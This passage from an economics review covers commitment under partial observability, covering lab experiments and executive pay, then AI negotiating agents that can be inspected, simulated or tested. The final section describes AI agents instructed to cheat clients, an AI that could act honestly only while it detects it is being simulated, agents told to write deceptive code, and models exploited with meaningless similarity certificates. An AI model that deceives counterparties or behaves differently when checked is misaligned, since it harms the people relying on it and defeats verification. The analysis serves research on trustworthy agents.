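| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, which is best against either reply. The follower answers with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can tell all four actions apart, the leader can commit to playing a or b with equal probability. The follower is then willing to play A, and the leader gets 6.5.

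Now suppose the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b is worthless, because the leader would secretly play a. But the leader can visibly use the second group, c and d, half of the time. It plays a in the first group and d in the second, and the follower randomises equally between A and B. The leader then earns 2.5 from either c or d, so it has no reason to switch secretly from d to c. It earns 4.5 from a and 2.5 from d, or 3.5 on average. When the follower can see half of the distinctions, the leader gains 1.5 of the 4.5 that full commitment would add.

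The gain from a clearer view can be abrupt. Conitzer constructs games in which the leader gets almost the maximum if all its actions are distinguishable and almost nothing if any two look alike. The leader has to convince the follower that it uses all its actions equally often. If two look alike, the leader always picks the more profitable one, and the follower takes advantage of the fact that the other is never used.

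In other games, the leader can commit even if outsiders can make only the smallest distinction between its choices. Suppose the follower can bet on a number or decline to bet, and wants to bet on a number the leader won't pick. The leader wants the follower to bet, but would then prefer to pick the same number. The follower declines if nobody can see anything about the leader's choice, but if outsiders can tell just two groups of numbers apart, the leader can visibly give up one group and the follower bets on a number from it.

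*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that in a two-player game, a leader who can fully commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws a plan at random and privately advises each player. This no longer holds with three or more players.

A trusted mediator can also help a leader whose commitment is only partly visible. In another of Conitzer's examples, the leader gets 1 without a mediator and 19/3 with one. A third of the time, the mediator tells the leader to take a visible action, which earns it 7. Otherwise, it advises the leader to take one of several hidden actions, which earn it 6 on average. This works only if the leader doesn't learn what the mediator told the follower. A leader who knew could choose the hidden action that exploits that advice and earn 12 instead of 6. The follower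 would foresee this and stop following the advice.

To see what is typical, Conitzer solved 1,000 games with random payoffs at each of several sizes, using the version with a mediator. Most of the value of commitment appeared when the number of distinguishable groups rose from one to two.

That is encouraging for leaders who can reveal only a little, but owners who write contracts don't face random payoffs. They need others to see the particular terms they are tempted to change. In the duopoly, a rule that made owner 1 publish his manager's fixed salary but not the bonus would give him no commitment value, because the salary doesn't affect output.

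## What experiments and company data show

When others see a leader's move with slight noise, the leader gains nothing by committing in Bagwell's pure equilibrium but keeps almost all of the gain in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Economists took these predictions into laboratory experiments in the late 1990s, mostly with students who played for small sums. They have also tested hidden delegates, false claims of delegation and secret supply contracts, and have looked for signs of commitment in executive pay.

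### Bagwell's game in a lecture hall

Huck and Müller ran the game at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Playing S cost the leader 1.60 German marks, and a favourable response earned the leader 3.20. These incentives matched Bagwell's example, so theory predicts the same equilibria with the same odds.

The 120 students in the main sessions came from an intermediate economics course. They kept the same role for five rounds and met a new opponent in each. A third of them played without noise, a third with 1% noise and a third with 10%. Another 22 students then played ten rounds with 10% noise. In the noisy games, the leader stuck a note of their choice inside an envelope, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn of 100 determined whether the signal on the outside was true. The follower responded to the signal before opening the envelope.

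| | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise, five rounds | 10% noise, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play S (Stackelberg) | 69% | 74% | 47% | 61% |
| Both play C (Cournot) | 22% | 13% | 40% | 24% |
| Other outcomes | 9% | 13% | 13% | 15% |
| Leaders playing S in the first round | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 11 |
| Leaders playing S in the last round | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 11 |
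| Leader's average earnings from S, in marks | 4.47 | 4.45 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| Leader's average earnings from C, in marks | 3.34 | 3.95 | 3.79 | 3.80 |

At 10% noise, most leaders began with the Cournot action (C), as Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts, and then moved away from it. The Stackelberg action (S) earned them more than C in every session, and they learned this within a few rounds. The Stackelberg share was higher at 1% noise than without noise, but this probably doesn't mean that noise helps. Huck and Müller thought that the students playing without noise had understood the game by the second round and were bored. Only three of the 23 C choices in that game followed a bad experience with S.

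Followers trusted the signal. In the noisy games, they chose C less than 8% of the time when the signal was s. In the game without noise, followers who saw a real S chose C about 10% of the time.

Trusting the signal is different from playing the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, which requires followers to answer c with S some of the time. Across all rounds, the counts fit that equilibrium poorly. At 10% noise, followers saw c 84 times and answered with S 10 times (12%), while the equilibrium requires 37.5%. At 1% noise, they answered with S in 4 of 18 cases (22%), while the equilibrium requires 49%. Huck and Müller found that the last rounds were consistent with the equilibrium, but this test was weak because very few followers saw a c in those rounds.

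Followers were right to believe the signal. Leaders at 10% noise played C in 39% of games, far above the 10% that would have made a c signal uninformative, and 75 of the 84 c signals were true. Like Adolph's clumsy leader, these leaders broke the commitment often enough, for reasons of their own, to make the signal worth following. Followers who copied the signal made S the better choice for leaders.

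Each condition except 10% noise had only one session, and players in a session learned from one another, so the study has fewer independent observations than its number of games suggests. Huck and Müller's 2000 article covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006), which Müller co-wrote, summarises the article with a qualification, that followers ignore small amounts of noise but play converges to Cournot when the noise is high. The 10% noise in the working paper evidently wasn't high enough for this. Theory predicts a collapse at some higher level, because the game allows no commitment once the error rate passes 25%.

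Followers might also defer to anyone who has already moved, even if they can't see the move. Similar psychological effects appear in other experiments. Müller tested this explanation in *The quality of the signal matters* and found that the leader's power came from the quality of the signal, not from the follower's knowledge of who moved first.

### Followers who pay to look

In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Várdy (2004) let the follower either pay a fee to see the leader's move or trust the leader and pay nothing. Commitment kept most of its value when the fee was small but lost it when the fee was large.

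The players didn't follow the mixed equilibrium here either. In that equilibrium, the follower looks with a probability that makes the leader indifferent, and this probability doesn't depend on the fee for looking. The actual followers looked less often as the fee rose.

Bagwell's example shows why this behaviour would make commitment work at low fees and fail at high ones. If followers play S when they haven't looked, S is the leader's better choice as long as followers look at least half the time. Suppose followers think that one leader in five plays C. Looking is then worth 0.2 to them, so many will pay a fee of 0.05, enough to keep S the leader's better choice, but few will pay 0.4.

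In the theory of the previous sections, a follower who is certain of the leader's choice won't pay even a cent to see it. The experiment suggests that people are seldom that certain about a stranger's choice, which supports Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's argument that the extreme results require an unrealistically confident follower.

### Followers who punish

A leader with only two choices claims either the whole advantage of moving first or none of it. *Noisy leadership* (Güth, Müller and Spiegel, 2006) gave each firm in a duopoly 20 quantities to choose from, according to *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010), a survey of such experiments. The follower either saw the leader's quantity exactly or saw nothing.

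Theory predicts that leaders gain gradually more as followers become more likely to see their moves, as with the manager's contract that sometimes leaks. In the experiment, leaders' gains did rise with that probability, but only weakly, and they were smaller than predicted.

Followers' behaviour explains much of the shortfall. Followers who could not see the leader's quantity tried to guess it and chose their best reply to that guess. Those who could see it hardly ever produced less than their best reply and tended to produce slightly more. Güth, Müller and Spiegel conclude that followers considered the equal Cournot outcome fair and punished leaders who tried to take more. Leaders then behaved less aggressively.

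Such punishment costs the follower little. If the leader makes 6 units, the follower's best reply is to make 3, which earns it 9. If the follower makes 4 instead, its profit falls by only 1, while the leader's falls from 18 to 12. Even mild resentment can remove most of the commitment value. Suppose the follower adds a quarter of a unit to its best reply for every unit the leader makes above 4. The leader then does best by making about 4.7 units and earns about 16.3, barely more than the 16 it would earn without commitment.

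Commitment can also lose value when everyone observes it perfectly, so imperfect observation can't be the main cause. Hildenbrand describes an experiment by Steffen Huck and colleagues (2001) with 134 students, in which the leader should have made 12 units and the follower 6. When students met new opponents, leaders mostly made less than 12 and followers typically made more than 6. In a later experiment by Fonseca and colleagues (2006), firms chose when to produce. Leaders made more than the Cournot quantity but earned less than firms that produced at the same time, so their commitment had a negative value even though the follower saw it perfectly.

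Followers have no such grievance in price competition. Kübler and Müller (2002) ran a price game with two firms. In theory, each earns 53 if both choose at once, but if one leads with a higher price, the leader earns 58 and the follower 68. Median prices in the last five rounds matched the theory when opponents changed between rounds. The follower gains more than the leader, so it has no reason to retaliate. An owner who publishes a manager's contract may therefore gain less than the models predict from a commitment that hurts the rival, even if nobody doubts the contract.

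### Demands that the other side may miss

Fischer and colleagues also ran their own bargaining experiment. Sixty people in Berlin played 60 rounds each with changing partners. In each round, a proposer demanded a share of 100 points. The responder saw this demand with a known probability and could then accept or refuse it. Otherwise, the responder named a demand without seeing the proposer's, and both got nothing if the two demands added up to more than 100.

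An equal split is the natural prediction if the responder never sees the proposer's demand. A selfish responder who always sees it accepts anything, so the proposer takes everything. When the responder sees the demand with a probability w between 0 and 1, Fischer and colleagues predict a demand of 100/(2 − w). They use risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when each player is unsure what the other will do.

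| Chance that the responder sees the demand | Predicted demand | Average demand | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 24% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 19% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 4% |
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 6% |

Proposers demanded more when responders were more likely to see the demand, as predicted, but the increase was small. When that probability was 90%, responders refused 22% of the demands they saw. Responders who didn't see the demand didn't lower their own demands enough to accommodate the proposer's, and their talks failed 43% of the time.

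Proposers even seem to have earned less when they were more likely to be seen. At 90%, they demanded 58.6 points on average and failed to get a deal in about a quarter of the talks, so they earned at most about 44 points per round. At 10%, they earned about 47. The commitment was real in the sense that the proposer's demand was fixed, but people on the other side were willing to give up points to resist it.

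This shows that a contract the other side can see clearly may offend them as well as threaten them. It doesn't show that commitment always fails in bargaining, because proposers lowered their demands as the sessions went on and may eventually have found the most profitable level.

### Delegates who take the blame

Hiring a delegate changes how people feel about an offer, apart from any commitment it creates. Fershtman and Gneezy studied this in an ultimatum game, where a proposer makes a final offer and a responder accepts or refuses it. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether the rules required one or made it optional.

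A final offer already commits the proposer, so the delegate can't have helped by adding commitment. *Lying about Delegation* (Sutan and Vranceanu, 2015) mentions two other explanations. One is that responders could no longer blame the proposer for an unfair offer, and the other is that they didn't want to punish the delegate by refusing it.

The more important result for the theory of secret contracts is that the responder's share fell when the proposer couldn't observe the responder's delegation arrangement, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, a responder gains from a secret contract only if the proposer thinks there is at least a 4/5 chance that the contract is tough. The proposers in the laboratory tended to expect a softer delegate, so a responder facing people with these beliefs would do better to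 bargain in person.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that strangers will infer toughness just because someone has hired a delegate, which was why secret contracts were expected to work. It doesn't rule out that delegates could gain a reputation for toughness in a trade where proposers keep hearing of refusals.

If delegation provides an excuse, a proposer may want the excuse without giving up control. Sutan and Vranceanu tested this with 255 students at a business school in Dijon. Each group of a proposer, a delegate and a responder had 200 points to divide. The proposer could openly offer the responder 80, or let the delegate choose between offering 80 and 30. In two of the three versions, the proposer could also secretly choose the offer of 30 and tell the responder that the delegate had made it. In that case, the delegate received 10 points for serving as a scapegoat.

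| | No lying possible | Lying possible | Lying possible, delegate may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who really delegated | 39% | 20% | 25% |
| Proposers who tried to claim delegation falsely | none | 43% | 53% |
| Low offers that responders accepted | 66% | 72% | 85% |
| Proposer's average payoff from real delegation | 95 | 100 | 115 |
| Proposer's average payoff from the open high offer | 115 | 114 | 120 |
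| Proposer's average payoff from false delegation | none | 115 | 130 |

When delegates could refuse to be scapegoats, 19% did, and the proposer then had to make the high offer. But more proposers tried to lie, so responders received false claims about as often as before.

In the version where lying was possible and delegates couldn't refuse, 78% of the low offers that came with a claim of delegation had not been delegated. Responders still accepted these offers at least as often as when every such offer really came from a delegate. They either believed the claim more than they should have or didn't much care whether it was true.

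The design can't separate these explanations, because proposers couldn't make a low offer openly. In a separate game with no delegate, other students accepted an offer of 30 in 54% of cases, but the proposer kept 170 in that game, so the comparison isn't exact. Each student also played nine rounds with changing roles, so their choices weren't fully independent.

Proposers can thus earn money by claiming, without proof, that they delegated the decision. But the claim works by excusing an unwelcome offer after it is made, whereas a commitment has to change what the other side does before the outcome is settled. A rival firm choosing its output has little reason to be more lenient just because someone else set the manager's bonus.

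### One supplier and two retailers

The clearest laboratory evidence that secrecy destroys commitment comes from supply contracts. In *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed a supplier that sells to competing retailers under secret contracts. The supplier wants to limit total sales to keep the retail price high, but each retailer worries that the supplier will sell too much to the other.

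The duopoly numbers illustrate this problem if the two firms are retailers and a single supplier with no costs offers each a quantity for a fixed fee. The retailers together earn most when each sells 3 units, which are worth 18 to each, so the supplier could collect 36. But once the first retailer has agreed to pay 18 for 3 units, the supplier can secretly offer the second 4.5 units. These are worth 20.25 to the second retailer, so the supplier can charge it 2.25 more, while the value of the first retailer's goods falls to 13.5.

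A retailer that foresees this won't pay 18. If each retailer assumes the other's contract stays as expected, secret offers settle at 4 units each, and the supplier collects 32. Public contracts would restore the 36, because each retailer could check before accepting that its competitor had bought only 3 units. A merger between the supplier and one retailer can have a similar effect, since the merged firm would hurt its own shop by selling too much to the other retailer.

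The loss depends on what retailers believe when they receive an unexpected offer. Suppose instead that a retailer assumes the supplier has made both retailers the same offer. It then values an offer of 4.5 units at only 13.5, because it expects total sales of 9. The supplier can't profit from increasing its offers, so 3 units each remains an equilibrium even when offers are secret. Theory alone doesn't determine which belief retailers will hold.

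In *Vertical Foreclosure in Experimental Markets* (2001), Stephen Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Christopher Snyder compared public offers, secret offers and a supplier that had merged with one retailer. Suppliers usually restricted sales to around the monopoly level with public offers or after a merger, but did so much less reliably with secret offers. The supplier has the same goods to sell to the same retailers whether its offers are public or secret, so comparing the two shows the effect of letting retailers see each other's contracts.

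Secrecy matters less if the parties can talk. In *Communication in Vertical Markets* (2017), Claudia Möllers, Normann and Snyder let the supplier chat with the retailers. Without communication, the supplier offered a total quantity near the Cournot level. Private chats with each retailer lowered the quantity about halfway to the monopoly level, and a chat open to all three lowered it all the way. The open chat solved the supplier's commitment problem, but it also strengthened the retailers' bargaining position, so they captured the whole gain.

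These results agree with the experiments on Bagwell's game more than they first appear to. People who receive a fairly good signal of someone's choice tend to act on it, but retailers who cannot see the other contract have no such signal, and many of them protect themselves against the worst case.

### Executive pay after a disclosure rule

Laboratory games can't show whether owners write managers' contracts with rivals in mind. Matthew Bloomfield's *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment* (2021) looks for evidence in revenue-based executive pay before and after a 2006 change in American disclosure rules. Public companies had long been required to disclose executive pay, but that year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's financial regulator, required them to explain more fully how they set that pay. Rivals could then more easily learn whether a manager's bonus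 depended on revenue.

Theory predicts that firms that compete in quantities will use revenue-based pay more once rivals can read their contracts. Bloomfield found that such pay became more common after the disclosure rule, and interpreted this as strategic commitment.

Other effects of disclosure could produce the same change. Boards often copy the pay plans of similar companies, and a rule that lets them read each other's plans makes copying easier. Shareholders who can see how a bonus works may also press for a measure they can check, such as revenue. Fuller filings also reveal terms that earlier ones left out, so a researcher must check that the contracts changed and not just their descriptions.

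Effects on competition are better evidence of commitment. Commitment should make revenue-based pay more attractive where firms compete in quantities and less attractive where they compete in prices, because aggressive managers provoke rivals to cut prices. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from copying. With commitment, a rival should also reduce its output when it learns of the bonus, and if both firms use public bonuses, their profits should fall. Without these product-market effects, an increase in revenue-based pay would show how owners responded to disclosure, but not that their commitment worked.

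Annual pay reports also arrive late, since they mainly describe the year that has just ended, after the rival has made that year's decisions. A report can support a commitment for the coming year only if the company tends to keep the same terms. Companies may also leave out targets whose publication would harm them competitively, and boards often have some discretion over the final bonus. A rival may therefore learn that revenue affects the bonus without learning how much, or whether the board will keep to the formula.

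Bloomfield's study provides stronger evidence that visibility affects how owners design pay than that rivals compete less aggressively in response to the resulting contracts. Showing this response would require data on what rivals knew, when they learned it and how they changed their output or prices.

### What more calculating players would do

The human players in these experiments departed from the theory in two ways. They trusted noisy signals, which helped the leader, but they also punished leaders who took too much. Players who calculate more carefully would probably do less of both.

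Commitment is more valuable when followers punish leaders less. A follower who cares only about profit doesn't retaliate, so the leader keeps its full advantage if the follower can see its move clearly and for free. The weak first-mover advantage in the larger laboratory games is therefore poor evidence of how such players would behave.

With a noisy view, it also matters whether the leaders calculate. A careful follower who met the Berlin leaders would also have believed the signal, because a c signal was usually correct. But this depended on some leaders continuing to play C, and in the last three rounds of the ten-round session only two of the 11 did, the same two students each time. They told Huck and Müller that C seemed less risky. If they too had switched to S, every remaining c would have been an error. A calculating follower would then have ignored it, and leaders could have gained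 by returning to C.

The players might settle into the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, but rationality doesn't require them to, and the Berlin data give little reason to think that followers would choose their responses with the probabilities it requires. When followers must pay a fee to observe the leader's choice and output can vary continuously, even a mixed equilibrium can't restore the leader's advantage. The remedy in *The Fragility of Commitment* depends on players sometimes making mistakes.

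A commitment that worked among students could therefore be weaker among people who reason better, even with the same signals and payoffs. Followers would need some other reason to look, such as private costs that vary from firm to firm. The leader could also let them look for free and always get an accurate report.

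## How much of an AI agent the other side must see, 2022 to 2026

A manager can only describe how he will play, but the user of an AI agent can hand over the agent's instructions, its code or a working copy to try out. The other side could then inspect the agent for free, and might get an accurate view of it.

Suppose Schelling's house buyer, who values the house at $20,000, sends an AI agent to negotiate with the instruction to refuse any price above $16,000. To treat this as a real limit, the seller must know how the agent will respond to a demand for $17,000. She must also know that the agent she has inspected is the one that will negotiate, and that the buyer can't overrule it. If she relies on a test or a report instead of reading the instruction herself, the results must be noticeably different for agents with a real limit and agents that are bluffing.

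### What to look at

Instructions affect how an agent plays. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Phelps and Russell (2025) gave language models cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish roles. The models' donations and willingness to cooperate changed accordingly, so it isn't enough for the other side to know which company's model it faces. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Imas and colleagues (2025) found that the outcomes of delegated bargaining also still vary substantially with the person the agent represents.

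Seeing an agent's instructions isn't enough either, because different models may act on the same words differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and finds that cooperation differs between developers and between generations of models. A seller who has read "be firm but reasonable" in an agent's instructions also needs to know which model will apply them.

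The other side doesn't need to see all of an agent's instructions, and in one sense it can't. Wärneryd (2014) showed in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* that no set of rules can contain every possible way of responding to the rules in the set. For any set, one can define a new rule that treats each member differently from the way that member treats itself, and this rule can't already be in the set. But players in a prisoners' dilemma can cooperate with much less information. Each only has to see which of two classes the other's rule belongs to, where rules in the first class cooperate with each other and all other rules defect against them. This tells each player how the other will treat a cooperator. Similarly, the house seller needs to know how the agent responds to prices above $16,000, but can ignore the rest of its instructions.

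### Whether the inspected agent is the one that plays

Formal models often assume that the other side can see what an agent is committed to do. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), users describe their preferences to software that then acts for them, and the platform is committed to running the published version. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that everyone sees the leader's commitment perfectly. But Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

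Swapping an AI agent's code is a form of secret renegotiation, but it is easier than changing a manager's contract, which needs the manager's consent. An AI agent normally has no pay to protect, so its user can rewrite the instructions alone. Preventing this requires an outside constraint, such as a platform that locks the instructions once negotiations begin or a smart contract that nobody can alter.

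Even a locked agent doesn't bind a user who can bypass it. If the agent walks away at $17,000, the buyer can phone the seller himself or send a second agent with a higher limit. For the limit to bind him, the buyer would need an obstacle like the one facing Schelling's board of directors, which could not meet again for months, and the seller would have to know about it.

Some evidence suggests that taking control away from users matters. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people handed their part in a group game to autonomous agents. Delegation increased cooperation, apparently because participants could no longer change course when others' behaviour upset them. Today's commercial agents usually let the user step in. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026) examines negotiations in which the user stays involved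 throughout, and finds that the user's presence changes how the agent behaves. A seller who has tested an agent on its own therefore can't be sure how it will negotiate with its user present.

### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose the seller can't read the agent's instructions but can run a test that flags 90% of exploitative agents and wrongly flags 20% of fair ones. By the formula given earlier, the test's informativeness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

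If the seller treats agents generously when they pass the test and not otherwise, a user who keeps his agent fair raises its chance of generous treatment from 10% to 80%. This is worthwhile only if his gain from exploiting the seller would be at most 70% of what generous treatment is worth to him. If generous treatment is worth $1,000, the test can support a commitment to fairness when the gain from exploitation is up to $700. If that gain is $800, no way of using the test can support the commitment.

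The $700 limit also assumes that the seller acts on the test's results, and she may have no reason to. Suppose that 5 agents in 100 are exploitative. On average, the test will flag 4.5 of them and 19 of the 95 fair ones. About four in five flagged agents are therefore fair, so if she wants to deal generously with any agent that is more likely fair than not, she should ignore the flag. But if sellers ignore flags, users have no reason to keep their agents fair. The test affects this seller's decision only if more than 2 agents in 11 (18%) are exploitative, so it has the same weakness as the noisy signals in Bagwell's game. A test that caught only 70% of exploitative agents but never flagged a fair one would have the same informativeness and avoid this problem.

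An agent's written reasoning isn't always a complete or faithful account of how it reached its decision, so it may not be a better source than a pass-or-fail test. What agents tell others may be even less complete. In the simulated markets of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), trading agents wrote private notes averaging 83.5 words and public messages averaging 40. A shorter message isn't necessarily misleading, but a counterparty who reads only the public messages can't tell what the agents left out.

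### Agents that know how similar they are

A user who won't publish an agent's code may still be able to show that the code closely resembles the other side's. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) studied agents that see only a single number, a noisy measure of how much their two programs differ.

In the main example, two principals each submit a program to play a prisoners' dilemma. Cooperating gives the other side 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, so each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Each program has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference between the programs is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus an error, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

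If both thresholds are 1, the measured difference never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. If one principal instead submits a threshold of 1/2, the true difference becomes 1/2, so his program almost always receives a number above its threshold and defects. The other program receives a number between 1/2 and 3/2 and still cooperates half the time. The deviating principal earns 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 on average, less than the 3 he would have earned with a threshold of 1.

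If cooperating gave the other side only 1.5, the same trick would earn him 1.75 instead, and the agreement would fail. The dividing line is a payoff of 2 from cooperating. This matches the earlier condition on informativeness, because changing the threshold shifts the signals by an informativeness of 1/2 and the temptation is 1.

Cooperation survives here in pure strategies, unlike commitment in Bagwell's game, because a principal who wants his program to ignore the signal has to submit a different program, and the other side's program responds to the difference. It helps that the errors in this example never go above 1, but cooperation doesn't depend entirely on that limit. With normally distributed errors and a value of 2, both principals still submit the same threshold in some equilibria. That threshold can't be higher than the most likely error, so the programs cooperate at most half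 of the time. Mutual defection is also always an equilibrium.

More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of the difference between the agents, even one that is always 0 or 1, can support any outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. They choose the measure to fit the desired outcome and assume that the agents can trust its value, which might come from a mediator or from evidence that both agents use the same code base.

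Similarity is probably less useful to someone who wants an advantage over the other side. In symmetric games with additive payoffs, and under some natural conditions on the similarity measure, both sides get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. Two firms could use such a measure to avoid a price war, but it wouldn't make either one a Stackelberg leader.

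This kind of cooperation is also difficult for software to learn. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoners' dilemma, where full cooperation paid −1 and full defection −5. Networks that started from random settings ended up at or near mutual defection. Others were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. When each network then learned to do its best against the other in its pair, 26 of 28 pairs remained partly cooperative, and the average payoff was about −2.8.

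*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows for many kinds of partial view. Each program receives probabilities for what the other program might be. These can identify it exactly, as when programs read each other's code, or reveal nothing. Between these extremes, a counterparty might be able to question a model without seeing its internal settings, or know only which company made it. In the paper's prisoners' dilemma experiments, a clearer view increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

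### Paying to run the other side's agent

If the other side has a copy of an agent, they can run it to see what it does. In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI serves her honestly, she and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to cheat, she loses everything and the company gains $150,000. Without a way to check, she keeps her money in the bank.

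Now suppose the company shares enough code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. If the company were always honest, she would not pay for the check, and the company could then cheat. In the equilibrium where she sometimes checks, the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice checks five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly. Cheating earns the company $150,000 the one time in six that she doesn't check, so it averages $25,000, the same as honesty. Alice gains $16,250 on average.

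This is the same balance as in Várdy's model of costly observation. The company earns as much as if it could bind itself to honesty, and the programmer's fee determines how often it cheats. At $1,000, the company would cheat 1% of the time, but Alice would still check five times in six. If the fee were above $20,000, she would do better to leave her money in the bank.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a low enough simulation fee creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of trust games. In these games, both players would gain if the simulated player could commit to an action, and ties between the simulator's best replies don't affect the other player. But the equilibrium in which the company would cheat and Alice stays away still exists. The model also assumes that the simulation is never wrong and that the AI can't tell it from the real transaction. An AI that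 could tell the difference might behave honestly only when Alice's programmer was simulating it.

An imperfect check can also work in this game. Suppose Alice can use the 90%-and-20% test for free and trusts only an AI that passes. An honest company then earns 80% of $25,000, or $20,000 on average, while a cheating one earns 10% of $150,000, or $15,000. Cheating pays six times as much if Alice trusts the AI, but an honest AI passes eight times as often. Honesty pays more even though the temptation is far greater than $25,000, because the company can cheat Alice only if she trusts it. The rule of 0.7 of the stake applies to games where the temptation is the same whatever the other side does. The check still requires Alice to have some doubt about the company, because otherwise she would ignore a failed test.

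Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running a copy of an agent may reveal only the odds of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this randomness can make simulation useless. In its version of the game, honesty earns Alice and the agent's owner $20,000 each, while cheating moves $100,000 from Alice to the owner. Alice gains on average from trusting any agent that is honest more than five times in six.

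The owner can therefore do better by making the agent honest just over five times in six instead of always, since Alice, who has already paid for the simulation, will still trust it. But she then gains almost nothing from trusting it and can't recover the fee. She foresees this and doesn't simulate, so they are back where they started. The same problem arises in every game where the agent can see the other side's move before it acts, as an AI does if it already holds the client's money.

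Alice is better off if she can secretly trust the agent with less. Suppose she has a safer way to invest, which earns each side $10,000 if the agent is honest and costs her only $25,000 if it cheats. The agent can't tell which option she has chosen. Full trust is now her best choice only if the agent is honest at least 88% of the time. The owner wants full trust, so he keeps the agent at least that honest. At 88%, she gains nearly $6,000 from full trust, enough to cover a small fee. Kovařík and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both sides profit, although the owner occasionally submits an agent that always cheats.

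### What AI agents do with what they see

These models assume that the other side draws the right conclusions from what it sees. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoners' dilemma. They asked each model for ten decisions at every level of similarity from 0% to 100%.

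With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. As the similarity score rose, six of the nine models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, most of them between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven out of ten decisions, and never at the highest scores.

The models' written reasoning explains part of the difference. Many of the cooperators treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. If cooperating makes it likely that the other player cooperates too, cooperating is the better choice. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it could not influence, in which case defecting is always better. The principals in Oesterheld and colleagues' model don't face this disagreement, because changing one program causes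 the other to respond differently. When agents only know they are alike, cooperation depends on how each one reasons about a player it can't affect.

The models also judged evidence poorly. Kundu and colleagues told them the source of each similarity score, and the sources ranged from tests of moral judgement to random die rolls and coin tosses. Agreement on coin tosses doesn't help predict how another agent will play, so a score based on it has zero informativeness. Only two of the five models in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, mostly recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score reached 100%.

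Unlike Bagwell's follower, who ignored an almost perfect signal, these models acted on a worthless one. A user could show such a model a meaningless certificate of similarity and defect while it cooperates. Training models to reject such certificates would prevent this, but it might also make them harder to convince with real evidence.

Code gives agents more information about the other side. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoners' dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. If it made mistakes equally often on cooperative and uncooperative programs, these figures would correspond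 to an informativeness of 0.76 and 0.68. Models were less accurate on programs that used randomness.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new version, an agent could read its opponent's code from the previous round. The researchers told some agents to use deception, including misleading code. These agents tried feints and other tricks but earned little more than their opponents. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a much stronger model wrote deceptive code for a weaker one to read. In a market where users pay for different models, such unequal matches may be more common than equal ones.

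The most direct experiment would have the same seller's agent bargain with many buyers' agents and see their instructions in only some of the negotiations. If the seller's agent conceded more when it could read a buyer's low limit than when it could not, the instructions would have commitment value. The studies above changed the agents' roles, the user's presence or a similarity score, or let agents read each other's code in simple games. They show that AI agents respond to information about the other side, but not that a seller's agent would lower its price after reading a buyer's limit.

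### What inspection gives away

A file that proves the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 may also mention that he values the house at $20,000, or that he has to move by June. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, warns that they may disclose their users' goals or constraints too freely. If the buyer's commitment then turns out to be weaker than he claimed, the seller can use those details to judge how much more he would pay.

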